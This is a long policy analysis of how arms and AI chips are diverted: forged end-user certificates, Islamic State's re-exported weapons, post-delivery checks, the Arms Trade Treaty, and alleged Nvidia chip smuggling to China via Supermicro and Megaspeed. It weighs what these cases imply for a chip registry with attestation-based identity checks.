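The importing state also has to confirm or reject the certificate before the weapons leave. In December 2012 a broker signed a contract to supply Libya's interior ministry with 5,000 pistols made by Caracal, a company owned by the United Arab Emirates. The end-user certificate, signed the following month, was for 15,000. It went to the Libyan embassy in the Emirates for approval, but the embassy did not ask Caracal to stop the deal until February 2014, saying that the ministry knew nothing about it. By then Caracal had delivered 1,500 pistols, according to UN findings quoted in Armament Research Services' *Arms diversion in Libya*.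 An official who compared the contract with the certificate would have noticed the mismatch a year earlier.

### Forged certificates for Liberia

Between June and August 2002, six flights carried more than 200 tons of weapons from Yugoslavia to Liberia, which had been under a UN arms embargo since 2001. The cargo included automatic rifles, hand grenades, mines and missile launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Says Liberia Illegally Importing Arms*. Brokers had supplied false certificates naming Nigeria as the customer. Temex, the Yugoslav company that sold the weapons, said it had considered the deals legal.

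The smugglers also prepared two sets of flight papers. The cargo lists and flight authorisations gave Nigeria as the destination, while separate requests for the same aircraft to fly to Liberia described the load as "mining drilling equipment" for a diamond mine (UN News, 2002). No one could notice the contradiction without comparing the two sets.

A UN investigator told RFE/RL that the Yugoslav authorities had not known about the diversion, but criticised them for relying on a standard paper procedure. Neither the authorities nor Temex had heard of a West African moratorium on small arms that applied to Nigeria. If they had, they would have had good reason to ask Nigeria about such a large order, and its answer would probably have exposed the forgery.

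Smugglers can also use a forged certificate to redirect weapons that a buyer has rejected. Giezendanner, Mensah Sackey and colleagues (2025), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, describe a dealer who supplied more than 2,000 assault rifles to Uganda. The Ugandan government found that one consignment did not match the contract, and the dealer agreed to take it back. Instead, the dealer resold the rejected rifles with a forged Guinean certificate, and the arms trafficker Viktor Bout flew them from Uganda to Liberia. A chip registry would likewise need to cover returns, because a reseller could report that a customer had sent back a faulty server and then sell it to somebody else.

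### A genuine certificate with a false user

Contacting the buyer's government does not help if its officials are part of the scheme. In 1994 the Rwandan regime, which had just come under an arms embargo, sent a senior defence official to the Seychelles with a South African broker. They negotiated for ammunition and weapons, including 5,600 rifles, and claimed to be buying for neighbouring Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). According to Giezendanner and colleagues, Zairean officials helped transport the shipment and provided a certificate naming Zaire's military as the user.

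Those officials would have confirmed the certificate to any exporter who telephoned them. Like the tags on smuggled coltan in Rwanda, the document was genuine but contained false information. To discover the fraud, the sellers would have had to ask who the negotiators were, who was paying and whether Zaire's army needed the weapons.

Simpler frauds exploit the exporter's trust in a foreign institution that isn't involved in the deception. In the *Otterloo* case, named after the ship, arms dealers posed as brokers for Panama's police and used false certificates and purchase orders to obtain assault rifles from the Nicaraguan government. The ship took the rifles to a Colombian paramilitary group without stopping in Panama. Nicaragua could have uncovered this fraud by contacting the Panamanian police, whereas contacting Zaire would have produced a false confirmation.

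### Broken promises and the weapons of Islamic State

A certificate can also be genuine and accurate when the buyer signs it but become worthless when the buyer gives the weapons away. The best evidence comes from *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) by Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that examines weapons in war zones. Its teams followed the front lines in Iraq and Syria from July 2014 to November 2017, making 111 site visits and recording 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition that Iraqi, Kurdish and other forces had recovered from Islamic State.

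The investigators photographed the items and noted their markings, then asked manufacturers and governments to look up selected serial or lot numbers in their export records. A lot number identifies a production batch, so it can link a rocket to a shipment of thousands but not to a particular crate. The investigators could not trace many of the items. Small-calibre rounds made up almost 93 per cent of the ammunition, and most loose rounds have no lot number.

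Several items led back to sales by Bulgaria and Romania to the US Army, which had issued a certificate for each of them:

| Item | Exported to the US Army | Found | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian machine gun | December 2012 | Near Tuz Khurma, Iraq, August 2014 | 21 months |
| Bulgarian 40 mm rocket | June 2014 | Near Al Hasakah, Syria, May 2015 | 11 months |
| Bulgarian anti-tank missile tube | 12 December 2015 | Ramadi, Iraq, by 9 February 2016 | 59 days at most |
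| Romanian 73 mm rocket | March 2016 | Mosul, Iraq, September 2017 | 18 months |

In these certificates, the United States stated that it was the sole end user and promised not to pass the weapons on without the supplier's consent. It then sent them abroad without telling the suppliers, apparently to Syrian opposition groups, which it has acknowledged supporting through Jordan and Turkey. Conflict Armament Research found that Saudi Arabia had also made unauthorised transfers. The United States did not answer the organisation's questions about the items in the table.

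One batch of Romanian rockets shows how the weapons could have reached Islamic State. Romania exported the batch of 9,252 rockets to the US Army in December 2014. In mid-2016, Islamic State released a video of a crate from the batch, captured from the New Syrian Army, which the United States had armed and trained. Iraqi forces recovered rockets from the batch near Fallujah in late June, and investigators later found more in Tal Afar and Mosul. Capture explains this case well, but Conflict Armament Research could not rule out that some weapons had gone directly to Islamic State from Jordan or Turkey.

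The missile's paperwork included a delivery confirmation. The records were correct up to delivery, and a chip registry would also have shown the right owner and a confirmed transfer. Only a later report from the owner or a check of the missile could have revealed what happened over the next 59 days.

These cases do not show how much of Islamic State's arsenal came from broken end-user promises. Reuters' *Arms supplied by U.S., Saudi ended up with Islamic State, researchers say* (2017) reported that the group had looted most of its weapons from the Iraqi and Syrian armies. The sample was also not random, because the investigators could examine only what local forces showed them and chose the most significant items to trace. They suspected that soldiers had already taken some of the most prized rifles.

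Re-exports probably mattered more for ammunition than for guns. Less than 2 per cent of the weapons dated from 2010 or later, compared with more than 15 per cent of the ammunition. Nearly 40 per cent of the anti-armour rockets found in Iraq had been made since 2014. Recent deliveries can therefore make a large difference to an armed group that needs a particular type of weapon, even if they are a small share of its weapons overall.

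European Union rules require member states to consider whether a buyer has kept earlier re-export promises before they license further sales to it. Bulgaria and Romania kept supplying the US Army until at least March 2016, although they may not yet have known about the diversions. They would also have found it hard to refuse a powerful ally. A chip registry could face a similar problem if the United States, one of the governments most able to enforce the registry's rules, secretly moved registered chips to a partner.

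### Checks after delivery

Exporters can visit buyers to check whether they keep their promises. The largest published programme is Blue Lantern, in which the US State Department checks military exports it has licensed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* makes all such exports subject to these checks, but officials select only a few hundred a year. In the 2025 fiscal year they began more than 390 checks in 82 countries, up from 292 in 70 countries the year before, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

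Officials closed more than 350 cases that year and judged 27 per cent of them unfavourable. Some checks take place before the State Department issues a licence or before the goods leave, so an unfavourable result may have prevented a diversion, and the 27 per cent does not measure the share of American weapons that buyers diverted. The most common reason for an unfavourable result, recorded in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. In 29 cases officials found damaging information about a foreign company or considered it unreliable, in 20 they could not confirm an order or delivery, and in five the buyer lacked secure storage, though it may still have had all its weapons.

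Officials also look where they expect trouble. They compare export applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names and use the matches to help choose cases. An invented example shows how much this can raise the unfavourable share:

| | Exports | Share with a problem | Exports with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watch list | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Not on the watch list | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
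| All exports | 10,000 | 2.45% | 245 |

If officials checked 100 exports from the watch list, they would expect about 30 unfavourable results, even though fewer than 3 per cent of all exports had a problem. Some diversions can also be missing from the published share, because a buyer can pass a check in March and resell the weapons in June.

Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret for the same reasons. The unfavourable share in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent in 2025, but the region accounted for only 4 per cent of new checks, or about 16, so a handful of cases could have caused the increase. Inspectors of AI chips would learn more about the overall diversion rate if they checked some chips at random and reported those results separately from checks on suspicious buyers.

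The US government also sells weapons directly to other governments, and it relies mainly on the Defense Department to notice violations in those sales. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations in February 2025. The State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019, and GAO found that the State Department could not show whether it had assessed most known incidents against the legal reporting criteria. Some of the possible violations may have been minor or mistaken, but nobody can tell how many if officials do not record their decisions.

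Staff abroad had no clear rule about which incidents to report and told GAO that they used "professional judgment". More people and money can improve monitoring. Pentagon auditors at first criticised the tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine, then found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks, according to The Intercept (2025). Ukraine also had a strong interest in cooperating, which a buyer who planned to resell would lack.

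Inspectors may also have conflicting duties. In a separate review of firearms exports, GAO found that Commerce Department staff abroad could introduce an American gun company to a foreign distributor and later have to investigate that distributor. The department had no guidance on separating the two jobs.

When Switzerland and Germany approve certain arms sales, they reserve the right to inspect the weapons after delivery. Switzerland introduced this in 2012, and Germany started a pilot programme in 2015 that focused on small arms sold outside the European Union and NATO. The buyer agrees in the certificate that officials from the exporting country may visit and check that the weapons are still there. If the buyer later refuses, the exporting country can stop further deliveries without proving that the weapons were diverted.

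Smaller exporters may not have the staff for such visits. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/612* (2026) allows Conflict Armament Research to carry out post-delivery checks for EU governments that request them. The decision gives the group €6 million for these checks and its wider tracing work. Shared inspectors could also suit a chip registry, because many countries will have too few AI chips to justify their own specialised team.

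### The Arms Trade Treaty and brokers

Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires every member involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion. An exporting member must assess the risk and consider ways to reduce it, such as asking for more documents or refusing the sale. A member that detects a diversion must take appropriate action, such as warning other countries along the route. The article does not explicitly cover ammunition, although Islamic State's recent supplies consisted largely of it.

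The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) had 118 members in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). Another 25 states have signed but not ratified it. They include the United States, which announced in 2019 that it did not intend to join.

Brokers, who arrange sales between other parties, were a main subject of the treaty's 2026 meetings. Article 10 requires members to regulate them but does not define brokering, and national rules differ widely, as Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) explains. Some states control only brokers working on their territory, while others also control their citizens who broker abroad.

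A broker can exploit differences in how countries regulate brokers. Suppose a citizen of country D moves to country E and arranges a sale from A to C. D regulates brokers only within its borders, and E does not regulate them at all. The weapons never enter D or E, so neither government learns of the deal. Hunter-Perkins found that at least 21 treaty members apply some controls to brokers abroad, but that 24 per cent had not yet started to implement the treaty's duty on brokering. No member reported keeping records of brokers who had broken its laws.

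Exporters can also hide the broker from the officials who assess the sale. In 2016 Conflict Armament Research found ammunition with an armed group allied to South Sudan's government. EBS Investments, a company registered in the Seychelles, had bought it two years earlier for Uganda's defence ministry. The exporter had blacked out the company's name on the papers it gave to the licensing authority, and said it did so to protect commercial secrets. The Seychelles company register did not record who owned EBS. Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that EBS had diverted the ammunition, but one of EBS's owners was the dealer who had resold the rifles rejected by Uganda, a link that licensing officials could not have discovered from the papers they received.

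In August 2026 the treaty's members called on one another to regulate brokering effectively, and scheduled further talks on enforcement and on other companies involved in transfers, including shipping firms. They also asked governments to send enforcement officers to the Diversion Information Exchange Forum, where members and signatories discuss actual cases. Sending these officers could help more than another definition of brokering, because two governments that each know part of a broker's history can identify a pattern neither would notice alone.

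### Why transit states often let shipments through

The treaty requires less of transit states than of exporters. Article 9 requires members to regulate transit only "where necessary and feasible", so a government with few resources can easily justify doing nothing. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which all have major ports, attended the 2026 conference as signatories, so they were not yet bound as full members.

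Many members also lack the necessary laws. According to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), many have not yet adopted a comprehensive list of the goods they control. Existing firearms and explosives laws may cover some of these goods, but they often omit other military equipment. Some governments also consider themselves only importers and overlook their role as transit countries. Without these laws, a customs officer who finds a suspicious crate may have no clear legal grounds to hold it.

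Even with a suitable law, customs officers need to recognise the goods. Brokers describe weapons as machinery, change the destination during a voyage or spread a deal over so many countries that officials in each see only a harmless part. In April 2024 US prosecutors charged two people over an alleged plan to ship arms to Sudan and Iraq through Guatemala, with false buyers in Cyprus. A front company in Benin was involved in the payments. A customs officer in Guatemala would have had little chance of connecting the cargo with Sudan without information from the other countries.

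Transit states often have little motive to intervene, too. A transit state must pay for inspections and may lose business if they delay lawful cargo, while another country suffers most of the harm from a diverted weapon. Some officials also profit from the shipment or support its recipient. Zaire's officials had the power to stop the rifles for Rwanda but helped to move them.

AI chips would be even harder for a transit state to stop. A customs officer who opens a crate of rifles knows what they are, but may have to open a server's case and look up the model to tell whether it contains controlled chips.

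## How AI chips have been diverted to China

Smugglers can sell AI chips fairly openly in China, because trading in chips that the United States restricts is not a crime there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites two newspaper investigations from 2024, which found more than 70 sellers and nearly 100 sellers respectively. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times what the server manufacturer charged. A dealer who paid $40,000 for a chip might resell it for $60,000 to $80,000, which would easily cover the loss of *OHGOOD*'s proposed deposit.

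Demand for smuggled chips also rises when the rules tighten. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for lawful sale in China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July.

### Where the record stops

Nvidia says it sells mainly to well-known partners, including server manufacturers, that help it comply with export rules (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*). Manufacturers such as Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte then sell servers containing the chips to data centres, directly or through distributors and resellers. Each company normally knows its own customer, but they keep no shared record of where the server goes next.

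A server built by Gigabyte and containing banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai. Gigabyte said it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), but that does not explain how the server got from there to Shanghai. The case shows the limits of a manufacturer's own records. American gun traces have a similar limit, as they often end at the first retail buyer.

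Some chips reappear in Chinese purchasing records. *Covert Compute*, by C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, from companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. If investigators had the chips' serial numbers, they could ask the manufacturers to identify the first buyers, but a Chinese university has no obligation to give those numbers to a foreign investigator.

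### The Supermicro indictment

The largest prosecution so far concerns $2.5 billion of servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged two employees of a server manufacturer and an outside broker with conspiring to send the servers to China without a licence, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The Justice Department does not name the manufacturer, but it is Supermicro. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company and sat on its board. The defendants are presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

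According to the indictment, Liaw and a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then shipped them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025.

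The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought, while the $510 million covers only about three weeks. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, alleges that "most of the servers" went to China. Those servers would be worth more than $1.25 billion, but prosecutors have not published a total.

Supermicro's compliance staff relied on documents that the defendants and Company-1 had prepared when deciding whether to approve the sales. Calling Company-1 would not have helped, because its executives would have confirmed the story, just as Zaire's officials would have confirmed the certificate for Rwanda's rifles. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived Supermicro's auditors and US Commerce Department inspectors.

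According to the indictment, Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers. An official who compared its orders with the floor space and electricity supply of its data centres would have had grounds to stop the sales, much as an inspector can question a Rwandan mine that reports more ore than it could dig. The Supermicro audit that prosecutors describe did not take place until August 2025, three months after the $510 million of servers had left.

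Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself, and two of its board members are leading an internal investigation (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*). The allegation that the defendants misled compliance staff supports the company's position, but this defence is weaker than usual because one of the defendants helped to govern the company.

Investigators in Taiwan have separately pursued a similar scheme. They searched Supermicro's offices there in June 2026, and in July they detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying business documents. They have not accused either company. Nvidia replied that smuggling was a "nonstarter" and that diverted products would get no service, support or updates. Dealers in China evidently find buyers anyway, so the threat is either too weak to deter them or not enforced.

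### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, rents out AI chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, it was previously 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's complicated ownership and concluded that some ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Thairath Online explains that the figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks that Megaspeed owned at its sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted by Epoch AI. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports.

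As with any comparison of quantities, the gap does not show where the chips went. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Others may have arrived after the count, or Megaspeed may have sold them lawfully. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them went to China. With a registry of serial numbers, investigators would have known which 50,000 chips to ask about.

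Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and reviewed its business over six months without finding evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia later said investigators had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the claims, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

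Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less reassuring when he testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026. He said Nvidia had learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and had put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025 (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). Megaspeed may have allowed fuller inspections at another time. But if it kept some chips out of the count, a clean result for the rest is weak evidence about the missing 50,000.

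Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia's ban, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chips may have come from a server manufacturer, since Epoch AI says Megaspeed's suppliers appear to have included Aivres as well as Nvidia, or they may have been deliveries on earlier orders. In either case, a chip designer's private blacklist depends on its partners being willing to apply it. Exporters of Rwandan coltan similarly found other buyers and tagging schemes after ITSCI suspended them.

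The US government took longer than Nvidia to act publicly. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024, and US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. In November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban, the department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The listing may still leave a gap for less powerful chips (Shilov 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*).

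### Estimates of the total

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90 per cent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

To estimate how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China, Epoch AI first listed 12 alleged cases of diversion found in indictments and news reports. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

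The increase depends on an assumed detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI's median is about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really did reach China:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
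|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 |

Epoch AI took its 25 per cent detection rate partly from studies of tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). No data on chip smuggling supports the figure. Epoch AI argues that the rate should be higher than for drugs because catching a repeat offender can expose earlier shipments. This is plausible for a company like Company-1, whose orders remain in a manufacturer's files, but less so for a small trader who moves a few dozen chips a month.

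Two unproven cases, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), also make up 89 per cent of the total. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by giving the Megaspeed allegation a wider range, but a trial or a proper inventory of Megaspeed's chips could still change the estimate substantially.

The other method starts from sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that Chinese companies import without a dealer. The median estimate for the two years was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, but the interval extends to 2.3 million because both the number of dealers and their sales are uncertain.

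The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging because the dealer estimate does not use the assumed detection rate. However, both rely heavily on investigative journalism, and several of the smaller cases are used in both.

Other estimates look much lower if the reader overlooks the units. CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, which is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's 660,000. But CNAS counted chips in a single year, while Epoch AI's figure is in H100-equivalents over two years. Epoch AI's comparison separates the two units, using CNAS for 2024 and an estimate for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk:

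| Median estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
| Chips, Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, CNAS and ChinaTalk | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| H100-equivalents, Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The two-year figures differ from the sums of the yearly ones because medians do not add up. Epoch AI's total is 23 per cent higher in chips but 47 per cent higher in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that smugglers carried newer, faster chips, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimates are also related, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's approach to counting dealers.

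### Trade figures between Malaysia and China

Customs records provide evidence of diversion that does not depend on assumptions about dealers or detection. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian figures. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

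The direction of the gap fits smuggling well. A Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring a server with restricted chips, but whoever ships it from Malaysia has good reason not to declare it. Freight and insurance could not explain why one figure is more than six times the other.

Re-exports might explain part of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures, since they produced an even larger gap between American and Mexican figures. If a Malaysian factory sells a server through Hong Kong, China may record it as an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records it as an export to Hong Kong. The category also includes servers without AI chips, so Juniewicz is appropriately cautious in describing the data as "consistent with" smuggling.

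Converting the gap from dollars to chips requires assuming a price. Epoch AI put the Supermicro servers at $2.5 billion and about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 a chip. At that price, $3.2 billion of servers would contain about 100,000 chips. Adding these to Epoch AI's April estimate could count some chips twice, because they may include chips from the Supermicro case and other known schemes.

C4ADS searched trade data for individual shipments and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Their value is equivalent to only 0.4 per cent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. National totals can reveal a large discrepancy even when shipment descriptions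 are misleading or incomplete, but they don't identify specific shipments for prosecutors to investigate.

### Enforcement in Southeast Asia and the United States

In early 2025 the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, and Malaysia's trade minister formed a task force with the digital minister, according to Fortune (2025). Later that year Malaysia began to require permits to export or transship AI chips of US origin. The requirement gave customs officers a legal reason to hold a suspicious server. Customs officers in many transit states lack a similar legal reason to hold suspicious weapons.

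Malaysian customs officers have since used the permit rule at Kuala Lumpur's airport. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, which had been declared as "computer components" and were to be sent elsewhere in Asia (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). On 15 October they stopped 30 more servers, worth about $12 million and described in the paperwork as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

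Officials have not revealed the October shipment's origin, destination or buyer, or who made the chips (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*). They may have good investigative reasons, but without these details outsiders cannot tell whether the servers were going to China or which manufacturer should review its customers. The seizures are small compared with the $3.2 billion gap in the 2024 and 2025 trade figures, although the permit rule may also have deterred an unknown number of shipments.

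Malaysia has more to lose than Cameroon did in the diamond trade, because it wants AI chips for its own data centres. In November 2026 it said it was working with Singapore and the United States to curb chip smuggling. Banking executives said lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The threat of tighter US controls therefore puts real pressure on Malaysia, but it also hurts data centre companies that have done nothing wrong.

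Singapore has relied on fraud law. In March 2025 its minister K. Shanmugam said that servers in one fraud case had gone to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, but investigators did not know whether the servers had stayed there (Fortune (2025)). Singapore has also confirmed an investigation into Megaspeed over corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. Taiwan uses similar laws because selling restricted chips to China is not in itself a crime there, though Taiwan is considering a ban.

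In a fraud case, prosecutors need to prove that a buyer lied to its supplier, which they can do without finding the servers. A registry would strengthen such cases if it required a signed statement of the new owner and location for each transfer. At present, a reseller may never have made a statement clear enough to prove false.

U.S. prosecutors have brought other cases, including one against three people accused of trying to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand (Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, inspects foreign buyers, but Convergence Analysis considered it underfunded even before these cases emerged. BIS would need many more inspectors to check every server in Southeast Asia.

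More inspections alone would not stop diversion. BIS inspected purchases by both Company-1 and Megaspeed. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the buyer's associates misled the inspectors, while Megaspeed cites its inspections as evidence of innocence. C4ADS calls for "meaningful post-sale end-user verification", but inspectors still lack a list of the chips that should be at each site. Slow disclosure is also a problem. According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the public learned of the allegations. Secrecy may have protected the investigation, but it left other suppliers without a warning about the same customer.

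By July 2026 Nvidia had tightened its own controls by drawing up a list of approved buyers and, at the urging of the White House, sending staff to customers' data centres. Its employees know the hardware better than most government inspectors, but Nvidia also profits from the sales, which is a reason not to leave such checks to it alone. Another is that senators have questioned Huang about a personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

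In May 2026, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the December Senate hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He also said Nvidia could not control how its chips moved through that chain and was learning from the news about some of Megaspeed's possible affiliates.

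Under the "knowledge" standard in US export law, whether Nvidia complied depends largely on what it knew. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that one Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company about Megaspeed. A registry could make it harder for a supplier to claim ignorance, because the supplier could see when a customer's registered chips no longer matched those it had delivered.

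### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the models home (Fortune, 2025). Megaspeed rents chips to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. US rules at the time allowed Chinese companies to rent chips for use outside China, and Nvidia saw this as a way to preserve American leadership in AI. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling excludes these chips.

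BIS changed the rules in November 2026, saying it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies based elsewhere if their ultimate parent is in one of these places.

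The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold is about 750 H100s, or 47 times the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft AI treaty would allow in an unregistered cluster. 750 H100s running at half speed would reach the treaty's prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The rule may restrict China's largest developers, but it would not enforce a limit on training as low as the treaty's.

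Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, but separate providers apparently do not, so a Chinese customer could rent less than the threshold from each of several providers. Rahman's simulations suggest that a developer could combine such sites for one training run, with some loss of efficiency.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, regardless of who will use them. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption, but the exporter must report those transactions. Licence applications and reports should give BIS a better record of chips in the main transit states, although it will still lack a continuous register of who owns the chips.

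Data centres that already rent significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

Enforcing the rental rule will require different records from those that expose smuggling, because a forbidden customer could use chips from abroad even if inspections and location tests showed every chip in its registered place. *OHGOOD*'s proposal to register renters would help, but a cloud company can reassign a chip to another customer within minutes. Inspectors would need the company's customer accounts and usage logs, and evidence of who ultimately controls each customer.

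## Checking registered chips by location tests and inspections

Customer accounts can show who is renting a chip, but an inspector also needs to know whether the chip is still in its registered data centre. The inspector can visit the site, or test the chip remotely by measuring how quickly it responds to a message. Either way, the inspector must first establish which chip they are checking.

### Identity keys

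Anyone who has seen a chip's serial number can engrave it on another chip or type it into a form. A secret key is much harder to copy, because the chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it. Avellar and Grunewald note that modern AI chips already have this feature, called attestation.

At the factory, the manufacturer gives chip 7302 two mathematically linked keys. The secret key stays inside the chip, and the registry stores the public key beside the number 7302. To test the chip, an inspector's computer sends it a long random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the computer checks the signature with the public key. A different chip can't produce a valid signature. Replaying a recording of an earlier signature doesn't work either, because the computer sends a new number each time.

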